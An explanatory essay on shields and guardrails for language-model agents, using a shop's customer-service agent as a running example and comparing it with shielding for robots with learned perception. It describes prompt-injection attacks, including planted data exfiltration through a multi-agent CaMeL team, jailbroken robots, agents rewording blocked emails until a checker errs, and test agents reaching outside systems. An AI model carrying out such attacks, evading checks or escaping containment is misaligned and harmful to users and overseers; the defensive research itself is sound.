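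The rule against revealing other customers' details needed a learned labeler because the agent could see every customer's records. The shop can instead give the agent permission to read only the signed-in customer's records in each conversation, and start each conversation with an empty transcript. The agent can't reveal Ben's address in an email to Ana if it never had the address. This also protects the chat, where the agent can leak something without making a tool call.

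Giving each customer a separate conversation and agent also makes the game smaller. Each shield tracks one customer's status and one deadline, so new customers no longer multiply the states. A daily cap on refunds still links the conversations, unless the shop gives each conversation its own share of the cap.

Vouchers have a similar solution. If a voucher is a balance on Ana's account instead of a code that anyone can spend, she can post a screenshot of the email without losing the money. The checkout enforces the rule that only her account can spend the voucher, so nobody has to predict what Ana will do. But her nephew, who knows her password, can still spend it, and she can no longer give it to a friend.

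### Drafts that a person confirms

When a message needs free text, the agent can write a draft for an employee to read and send. Software records the employee's click without error, so a shield can enforce the rule "no free-text email without approval". But the shop's actual rule is that the email must not reveal private details. Compliance with that rule now depends on the employee's judgment, and the employee will sometimes miss private details.

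Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired or overloaded reviewers to approve unsafe actions, and even an alert reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters. *APPA* (2026), which presents a system for tracking where an agent's data came from, also warns that mandatory approvals cause fatigue. If one draft in 1,000 leaks something, an employee who reads 200 a day will see about one leak in a working week. For fields such as medicine and finance, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an expert approve the agent's whole plan before it starts work. It acknowledges that if the expert approves a flawed plan, the outcome will be wrong even if people supervise every step perfectly.

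Confirmation works better when the person knows the fact firsthand. Ana knows whether she wants to return the laptop, so a confirmation button next to the order number and amount gives the shield a good label. But an employee who has never met the customers can't easily tell whether a remark about a neighbour's ring identifies somebody.

### Reversible transactions

A shield can permit a risky step if the system can always return to a safe state afterward. In the original shop, a cautious shield blocked every refund because the mail server might reject the confirmation email. The shop can combine the steps into one tool that reserves the money, sends the confirmation, and pays only after the mail server has accepted the message. If the server keeps rejecting it, the tool cancels the reservation.

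In databases, such a group of steps is called a transaction, and either all of them take effect or none does. The shield can now permit refunds without assuming that the server is dependable, because the confirmation rule holds either way. The safe-stop assumption now holds for refunds too, because an agent that halts doesn't leave one half finished.

Rollback can't undo what somebody has read. If the tool sent the email before reserving the money and the payment then failed, Ana would have a message promising money that wasn't coming. If an email revealed her address to a stranger, no later step could fix that. The shop could hold every email for ten minutes before sending it, but the delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so this approach still depends on a label.

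### Isolated environments

When a job needs a shell, the shop can give the agent a copy of the server that isn't connected to anything else and let it run any command there. The shield then doesn't have to model what each command does. It only has to assume that nothing outside the copy changes. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that can run each tool in a temporary container, a walled-off environment on the same computer. The container has no network access, a read-only file system, and a time limit. The tool and the rest of the system exchange only structured messages.

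A container doesn't stop information from leaking through an agent's results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that analyses a company's databases. Isolating its code doesn't make it less useful, but its charts and answers can still reveal private figures. The shop should therefore fill its copy of the server with invented customers.

Isolation is also an assumption about the environment, and it can be false. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the real systems of outside organisations, according to METR, a research group that investigated the OpenAI case, and Anthropic's disclosure. A shield whose model excludes changes outside the container has no label for such an event, so it would carry on as the tank's shield does when the gauge sticks. Somebody therefore has to monitor the traffic from outside the container.

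### What the shop can check, and what it loses

The original agent had four tools, and software could fully check only the order lookup and the refund. The redesigned agent might have seven.

| Call | Where the shield gets its facts | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order of the signed-in customer | Login and database | Questions about a relative's order |
| Refund with confirmation, to the original payment method | Login and database | Refunds to a new card |
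| Send a message from a list of templates | Login and database | Answers that nobody wrote in advance |
| Restart the web server | None needed | Repairs that nobody foresaw |
| Show free disk space | None needed | Other questions about the server |
| Send free text to the signed-in customer | An employee who reads the draft | Immediate replies |
| Run a script on the isolated copy | The container's settings | Repairs on the live server |

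Software can check five of the seven calls by itself. The free-text email depends on an employee, and the script depends on the container. The agent can pass most of the requests it can no longer handle to a person, so their effect on the shop depends on how many there are. The shop will hardly notice if one customer in fifty wants a refund to a new card, but it will notice if half of all customers ask questions that no template answers.

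### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

These tools limit what each call can do, but planted text can still influence which calls the agent makes. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to prevent this by using two language models. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' output, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The reader processes untrusted text such as emails and web pages, but it can't call tools and can only return a value.

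Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to tell Ben the status of the order mentioned in Ben's latest email. The program fetches the email, has the reader extract the order number, looks up the order and sends Ben the status. If the email also contains "refund all my orders", no refund is issued, because the program contains no refund call. But Ben could give the number of Ana's order, and the program would send him the status of hers. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, much as the provenance rules of Palumbo and colleagues do. A policy can then block Ana's record from being sent to anyone else.

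*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix the possible sequences of calls in advance. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. The program is therefore a finite model of the agent itself. A shield normally has to be ready for any call at any moment, but anyone with the program can see every call that might happen. Planted text also can't make the agent reword a blocked email until it passes, unless the program already contains such a loop.

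The guarantee doesn't cover judgements that depend on untrusted text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent that reads a paper to score it can be swayed by the paper, even if it never mistakes the text for a command. If the shop's program pays a refund whenever the reader finds a complaint justified, a customer can get a refund just by writing a convincing complaint.

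CaMeL's software also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which offers a formally verified alternative, reports flaws in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks untrusted data. Error messages can also carry information from untrusted data, untracked, into the new program that the planner writes after a failure. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

Teams of agents create a further problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator, but the coordinator included the summary in its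 request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the forbidden email.

They prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, if the agents can freely pass results along in their requests. For at least one user request, untrusted data will then shape the plan. To prevent this, they pass data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't see. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with the separate channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were a fixed set that didn't adapt to the defence.

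### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL's effect on task completion varies a great deal. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner fixes the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can open another file, but a fixed program can do so only if the planner included that step.

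Most other measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) repeats figures from CaMeL's developers, in which CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and 74.3% with o4-mini. The choice of planner can apparently matter more than the design. *SecureClaw* (2026) separately tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning on CaMeL's data policies cut its completion rate on the banking tasks by about half, to 37.5%.

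Fixed plans work poorly for conversations. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, another benchmark, and attributes it to tasks that develop over several turns and go beyond the first request. In the shop's customer chat, for example, Ana may ask about a parcel and then decide to return it. CaMeL is also designed for a trusted user, but the shop can't trust everybody who opens a chat. CaMeL would suit the manager's requests better than the customers'.

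Fixed plans also work best with typed tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer as a person would. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible states of the machine.

Some newer systems keep the tracking but let the agent take a different approach. In *APPA*, the agent can inspect untrusted data in a confined side session, so that the data doesn't restrict all of the agent's later actions. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs under the policies tested.

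### Checking the whole plan in advance

A checker can also examine a plan written as a program before any call runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns CaMeL's program into a finite-state machine with roughly one state per step. The machine can take either branch of a condition and repeat a loop any number of times. Each state's labels give the tool called and whether its arguments come from a trusted source. Anything uncertain counts as untrusted.

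A model checker, which is a program that explores every path through such a machine, then tests the shop's rules. The rules are in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can also say "on all paths" (A) and "on some path" (E). The rule that an email must eventually follow each refund becomes

$$AG(\text{refund} \rightarrow AF\,\text{email}).$$

A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce this rule, but CaMeLoT can, because it checks the agent's plan in advance. It rejects any plan with a path where a refund isn't followed by an email, and returns that path to the planner as feedback for a new attempt. But it treats each tool as a black box, so it can verify that the plan calls the email tool but not that the mail server accepts the message. The combined refund tool would cover that part.

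Nikolaou and colleagues tested such rules on an invented security team whose agent investigates alerts and can disconnect computers from the network. They wrote seven rules, such as "get human approval before disconnecting a computer", and one plan that breaks each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Because the researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, the comparison shows what the logic adds but not how often that addition matters.

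CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in advance. Most of the others depend on facts that only exist at run time, such as who can open a shared file. In a test without any attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Under both systems, 42 plans ran and succeeded, 22 ran and failed, and 17 were blocked. The systems disagreed on the other 16. An agent whose plans had to pass both checks would therefore have completed 42 tasks, or 43%. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planner to do better on the 22 failures. The rules themselves caused the 17 blocks, though the repair step, which was almost entirely switched off in this test, might rescue some of those plans.

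### How many written rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues studied symbolic guardrails, which check an agent's calls with ordinary program code instead of a language model. They began with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Only seven had rules precise enough to check, and in two of those the rules applied to single tasks.

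They then went through the rules for three agents with narrow jobs and judged that software could enforce 93 of 126, or 74%. Simple means were enough for 88 of these, such as checking a call's arguments against a database, requiring a confirmation click, or replacing the agent's text with a template. The other five needed temporal logic or tracking of where data came from. Most rules in this sample concern a single call, so a monitor can enforce them exactly and a shield would add little.

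| Agent | Enforceable rules | Runs that broke one, without → with checks | Tasks completed, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52 → 0% | 36 → 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20 → 0% | 68 → 70% |
| Car voice assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21 → 0% | 59 → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23 → 0% | 59 → 67% |

The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically clear, but the airline agent's gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because each blocked call came with an explanation, so the agent could try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

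The 74% figure warrants some caution. The researchers decided which rules were enforceable, language models wrote the medical rules, and the experiment covered only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The count also includes confirmations, which leave the decision to a person. Some checks also rely on facts supplied by the agent. For example, the airline's cancellation tool takes the customer's ID from the agent and compares it with the ticket owner's. An agent that has looked up the ticket could copy the owner's ID, so taking the ID from the login would be safer.

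The rules that software couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order in which the agent should ask questions, and common sense. Under one of these rules, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A designer could make this rule checkable by blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but few customers would think to do that.

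### Do real jobs fit closed tool sets?

An agent with seven narrow tools is arguably little more than a web form with a chat window. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, but argue that agents built for one application can be secure and still useful. Hong and colleagues make the same case for companies that cannot tolerate even one leaked database or irreversible payment. A customer-service agent has a known set of jobs, and the company already has software for most of them.

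The evidence that real jobs fit closed tools is weaker than the argument suggests. Four of the five benchmarks with checkable rules for a whole agent are about customer service. Benchmark tasks also fit their tools because the designers choose both together. None of these studies measured how much of a company's work would fit. The shop can find out by logging every request its closed tools can't handle and counting them after a month.

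The shop can also divide the work between two agents. One talks to customers through the closed tools, and a shield can cover nearly everything it does. The other has a shell on the isolated copy, without customer data or email, and an engineer reviews its repairs before applying them to the live server. This agent's safety depends on the container and the engineer.

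## Comparison with shields for robots that rely on learned perception

A shield for a self-driving car has the same weakness as the shop's shield. It is meant to keep the car from hitting pedestrians, but it relies on a neural network to detect them in camera images. If the network misses someone, the shield lets the car drive on, even though the proof still holds for the labels the shield received. Roboticists were dealing with missing, late and uncertain observations before language-model agents existed, so the shop's problem may be a harder case of an old one.

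### Keeping every possible situation in view

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, study agents whose sensors show only part of their surroundings. In one test world, an agent on a six-by-six grid has to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot. The agent sees only nearby cells unless it uses a move to scan the whole grid.

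The shield keeps the set of all situations consistent with what the agent has observed and done so far. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that could result. When the other robot might be just out of view to the south or east, the shield blocks moves in both directions but still allows a scan, which shrinks the set. Similarly, when the customer's identity is uncertain, the shop's shield can allow the agent to ask the customer to log in.

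The method needs a model that contains every transition that can really happen, but it doesn't need their probabilities. In 5,000 training episodes, averaged over six test worlds, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule 3,153 times and a shielded one never did. After training, the unshielded agent broke it 1,023 times and the shielded one still never did. When Carr and colleagues gradually withdrew the shield during training, the agent broke the rule only 27 times, so it had learned most of what the shield enforced. Withdrawing the shield abruptly led to 1,867 violations.

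The sets can become very numerous. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), their possible size grows exponentially with the number of observations that several states share. The paper uses smaller sub-shields to limit this growth.

This approach handles incomplete sensor readings better than incorrect ones. If a detector can report "clear" when a pedestrian is right in front of it, the model has to list "clear" as a possible observation in that situation. Because the method ignores probabilities, a "clear" reading then never rules out a pedestrian, and the shield may never let the car move.

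### Late observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield for cars that works with correct but old information. The shield receives the positions of all objects from a few steps ago and the actions the car has taken since. It computes every position the other objects could have reached by now and permits only actions that are safe for all of those positions.

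In the pedestrian example, each step lasts half a second, and a pedestrian can move at most one metre per step. The car must not exceed 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead. With a delay of two steps, a pedestrian last reported 6 metres ahead may be only 4 metres ahead, even before counting the car's own movement. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield brakes.

Researchers tested the shield in the driving simulator CARLA, with a driving program modified to be more reckless. To be safe, their model assumed more acceleration and less braking power than the car had. The shielded car never broke the rule, although rounding errors sometimes put the game in states where the shield had no safe action. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

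The proof assumes a maximum delay and a top speed for pedestrians. It also assumes that the late reports are true, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the camera never detects.

### Using the network's probabilities

A neural network usually outputs a probability, but a shield that needs a yes or no discards it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) puts the probabilities into a logic program. In its example, the network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to crashing when accelerating towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$.

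The shield then changes how often the policy $\pi$ chooses each action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the average safety of the policy's choices. Take a simplified case in which the car accelerates half the time and otherwise brakes, which is always safe. The average safety is 0.64. After shielding, the car accelerates 22% of the time, and the chance of a crash falls from 36% to 16%.

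Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the logic program, but this measure can be wrong. If the network gives a real obstacle a probability of only 0.05, the program calculates that accelerating is 95.5% safe. The program also treats its basic facts as independent, which can understate the risk when a single cause, such as fog, hides several obstacles.

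The method needs a model of only the safety-related part of the environment, but with less modelling, the shield makes dangerous actions rarer instead of forbidding them. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such actions still occur occasionally. The shield can look several steps ahead if the program also describes the transitions, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) warns that these may be cumbersome to specify exactly. This is a real drawback for a car, which has to look ahead to brake in time.

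### Several guesses instead of one

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, the statistical method that can also set the threshold for the shop's labeler. The test case is an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the plane in a simulator. A network reads the camera image and places the robot in one of 15 states (five distances from the line times three headings).

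The conformal version outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the robot may be on the line or to the left of it, for example, the shield rules out any steering that would be too risky from either position. This approach doesn't require a model of how a position produces an image, which Scarbro and colleagues consider infeasible to build.

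Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. It also made the sets of states larger, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was acceptable in every state in the set. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer runs.

Even with perfect perception, these shields give only a modest guarantee over many steps. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$, and the robot never gets stuck, the chance of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. This has the same form as the shop's bound for leaks. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting tested, the bound for 30 steps is about 96%.

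They don't prove a guarantee for the shielded robot when its perception is imperfect, because the calibration images come from a robot that moves at random, and the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it takes. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for later work. The shop has the same problem when its agent rewrites a blocked email.

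### Unknown dynamics

All of these methods require someone to know how the robot and its surroundings can move. Carr and colleagues state that if the model may lack transitions that occur in reality, it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantee. They also mention a way to learn a shield from experience, but the agent must take catastrophic actions before it can learn to avoid them, which might be acceptable in a simulator.

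Robot makers can instead use cautious limits, as in the CARLA tests, or estimate the dynamics from logs and accept a statistical guarantee, as Baheri and Wei did for their slippery grid. Either way, the engineer still has to list where a move could end up. This list is fairly short for a wheeled robot on ice, because the robot ends up nearby. An engineer can write a similar list for the shop's refund tool, but can hardly write one for an email.

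### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

Some robots have both problems, because a language model decides what they do. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) connects a rule checker to a household robot directed by GPT-4. A designer writes rules in English, such as "don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the fridge". A language model translates them into LTL, and an expert corrects the formulas. The checker blocks any action that would make the rules impossible to satisfy, and sends the language model an explanation so that it can try again. Like Agent-C, the checker is a monitor, because it only tests whether some legal continuation exists.

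The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rules and, after the slash, the percentage that achieved the goal. The first two tests used a simulated home, and the third used a real four-legged robot, Spot.

| Agent | Moving between rooms | Handling objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38 / 90 | 30 / 94 | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 56 / 100 | 56 / 100 | 34 / 98 |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84 / 76 | 94 / 88 | – |
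| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 |

The checker assumes "perfect truth value functions and transition model". In the simulated home, the software read the locations and states of objects from the simulator. On the real robot, the agents had access to each object's state, and the experiment assumed no mechanical failures. The results show that a checker follows many rules better than a language model does, but the experiments did not test perception. Yang, Raman and colleagues leave the use of neural networks to determine truth values to future work.

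A list of rules can't cover every building a robot may enter, so *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to write rules for the scene. Its system, RoboGuard, gives this model a few general rules, such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits", and a map of nearby places and objects. If the map shows a person in a hallway, the model writes temporal-logic rules to avoid the person and keep the hallway clear. Ordinary software then alters the robot's plan as little as possible to satisfy those rules. The second model never receives the user's messages, so the user can't use them to persuade it to drop a rule.

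This matters because people attack robots too. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers got three robots to do things such as deliver bombs, secretly watch people and block emergency exits. Under attacks of this kind, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. The software follows whatever rules the second model writes, so the robot's behavior still depends on whether those rules are right and the map is correct. If the map leaves out the person in the hallway, no rule will mention them.

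A 2026 system for four-legged robots is closer to the shield for the water tank. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, have a language model translate each command into 17 bits, which give the feet that touch the ground, the gait, the speed, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance. The shield enforces rules such as

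$$G(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$$

and, when a command would break one, replaces it with a permitted command, using functions computed in advance. A user can say "let's dance like a kangaroo", but the robot only ever receives 17 valid bits. This works much like the shop's typed tools.

The experiments covered four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when people gave the commands, or about once in a thousand steps. A language model that planned by itself broke them 560 times, and 356 times when it also received explanations of the corrections. With the shield, the robots never broke the rules, and each check took about 0.1 milliseconds.

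The proof assumes an adversarial but bounded environment. One example assumption is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator stays within that limit. The simulator also supplies correct sensor readings. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work as a first step and leave sensor noise and perception errors for later. They chose not to compute the robot's whole controller from a formal model because a small finite model can't faithfully represent terrain, foot contact with the ground, and uncertain perception.

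### Can anyone measure the true label?

Robots and the shop's agent both depend on learned labels, and the same mathematics applies to both. It requires inputs such as a miss rate, and the two cases may differ in how hard those inputs are to get.

People can often check a robot's perception with a more accurate instrument. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images in a simulator, which recorded the robot's exact position for each one. On a real taxiway, recording the position would take accurate positioning equipment but no judgement. The shop has no instrument that detects whether an email reveals a customer's identity. It can only ask people, and two careful employees may disagree about whether mentioning the man two doors down who bought the same ring reveals who he is.

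Shields for text agents and shields for robots that rely on learned perception differ in degree. A shop's payment records are more reliable than any camera, so software can check with certainty whether it has already refunded an order. Robots also need some labels that are hard to measure, such as whether a person at the kerb is about to cross.

### Does physics limit what can happen next?

The delayed shield works because a pedestrian can't get far in a second. A car can do terrible harm, but everything it can hit in the next second is within a few metres of its path. Much more can change in a second for an agent that acts through text and tools. In the second after a shop's agent looks up an order, a colleague can refund all of it, or an email can reach thousands of strangers if somebody forwards it to a mailing list.

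However, the physical limits in these models are partly the designers' choices. One metre per half-second is a brisk walk, so the shield's proof wouldn't cover a child who runs into the road. A shield for real streets would need a higher limit and would brake more often.

The shop can also set limits that no road has. For example, a refund tool that pays at most the price of the order, and only once, has a few possible results, and the database enforces them. If the agent has only closed tools like this one, its environment is more predictable than a road, and much more predictable than rocky ground is for a walking robot, but free text or a shell makes it less predictable than a road. Physics also isn't enough to predict the harm a robot does when that harm depends on what people do next, for example if it delivers medicine to the wrong patient. Predictability is therefore also a difference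 of degree, and either the agent or the robot can have the more predictable environment.

### Do human norms define the hazard?

A car hitting someone is a physical event, but whether a message pressures a customer depends on what people consider acceptable. Many of the shop's other rules, such as the one requiring authentication before refunds, don't need that judgement. Robots also have to follow norms when they work among people. For example, it is wrong for a robot to secretly watch somebody, even if it never touches them. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a delivery robot should keep out of a construction site, while a robot looking for victims after a disaster may have to enter one.

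Engineers replace norms with measurements where they can. The limit of 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian stands in for "drive carefully near people", and it works well because a car that obeys it will rarely hurt anybody. The shop's stand-ins are worse, since an agent can avoid the words "last chance" and still pressure a customer. Both fields make the same compromise, so the difference is again one of degree, though a large one. A better sensor doesn't help in either field where no good stand-in exists.

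### Do the errors depend on what anyone chooses?

A camera's mistakes depend mostly on light, weather and distance, none of which is adversarial. But the robot's choices affect those mistakes, as the calibration problem on the taxiway shows. A robot that learns by trial and error could also end up taking routes where its detector works badly, if those routes are faster and the shield interferes less there.

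People can deliberately cause errors in both learned perception and text agents, but attacks on text agents are often easier to attempt. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, among the most studied threats to reliable AI. An attacker on a road usually has to change something physical where the car will pass, while a customer can try thirty wordings on a shop's text agent from home in an hour.

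A bigger difference is that a text agent can change what the labeler has to judge. In the robot systems above, the uncertain label describes the surroundings, and the action is exact. When the shield blocks "accelerate", the robot has only a few other actions to propose, and none of them changes whether the network has detected the pedestrian. In the shop, the uncertain label describes the action itself. When the shield blocks an email, the agent can reword it, and the labeler has to judge the new version from scratch.

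An agent can keep rewriting an email until the labeler misjudges it. This problem comes closest to a difference in kind between text agents and robots, and the robot methods don't solve it. Tracking several possible situations helps if the shield doesn't know who the customer is, but not if the labeler is confidently wrong about an email. Conformal sets are reliable only when new cases resemble the calibration cases, and rewritten emails don't. A probabilistic logic shield would make a leak less likely on each attempt, but the agent can make many attempts.

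However, the difference between robots and software isn't absolute. A robot that answers passers-by in its own words has the shop's problem. The shop's agent avoids the problem as long as it sends only templates, because the shield can then determine exactly what each message contains.
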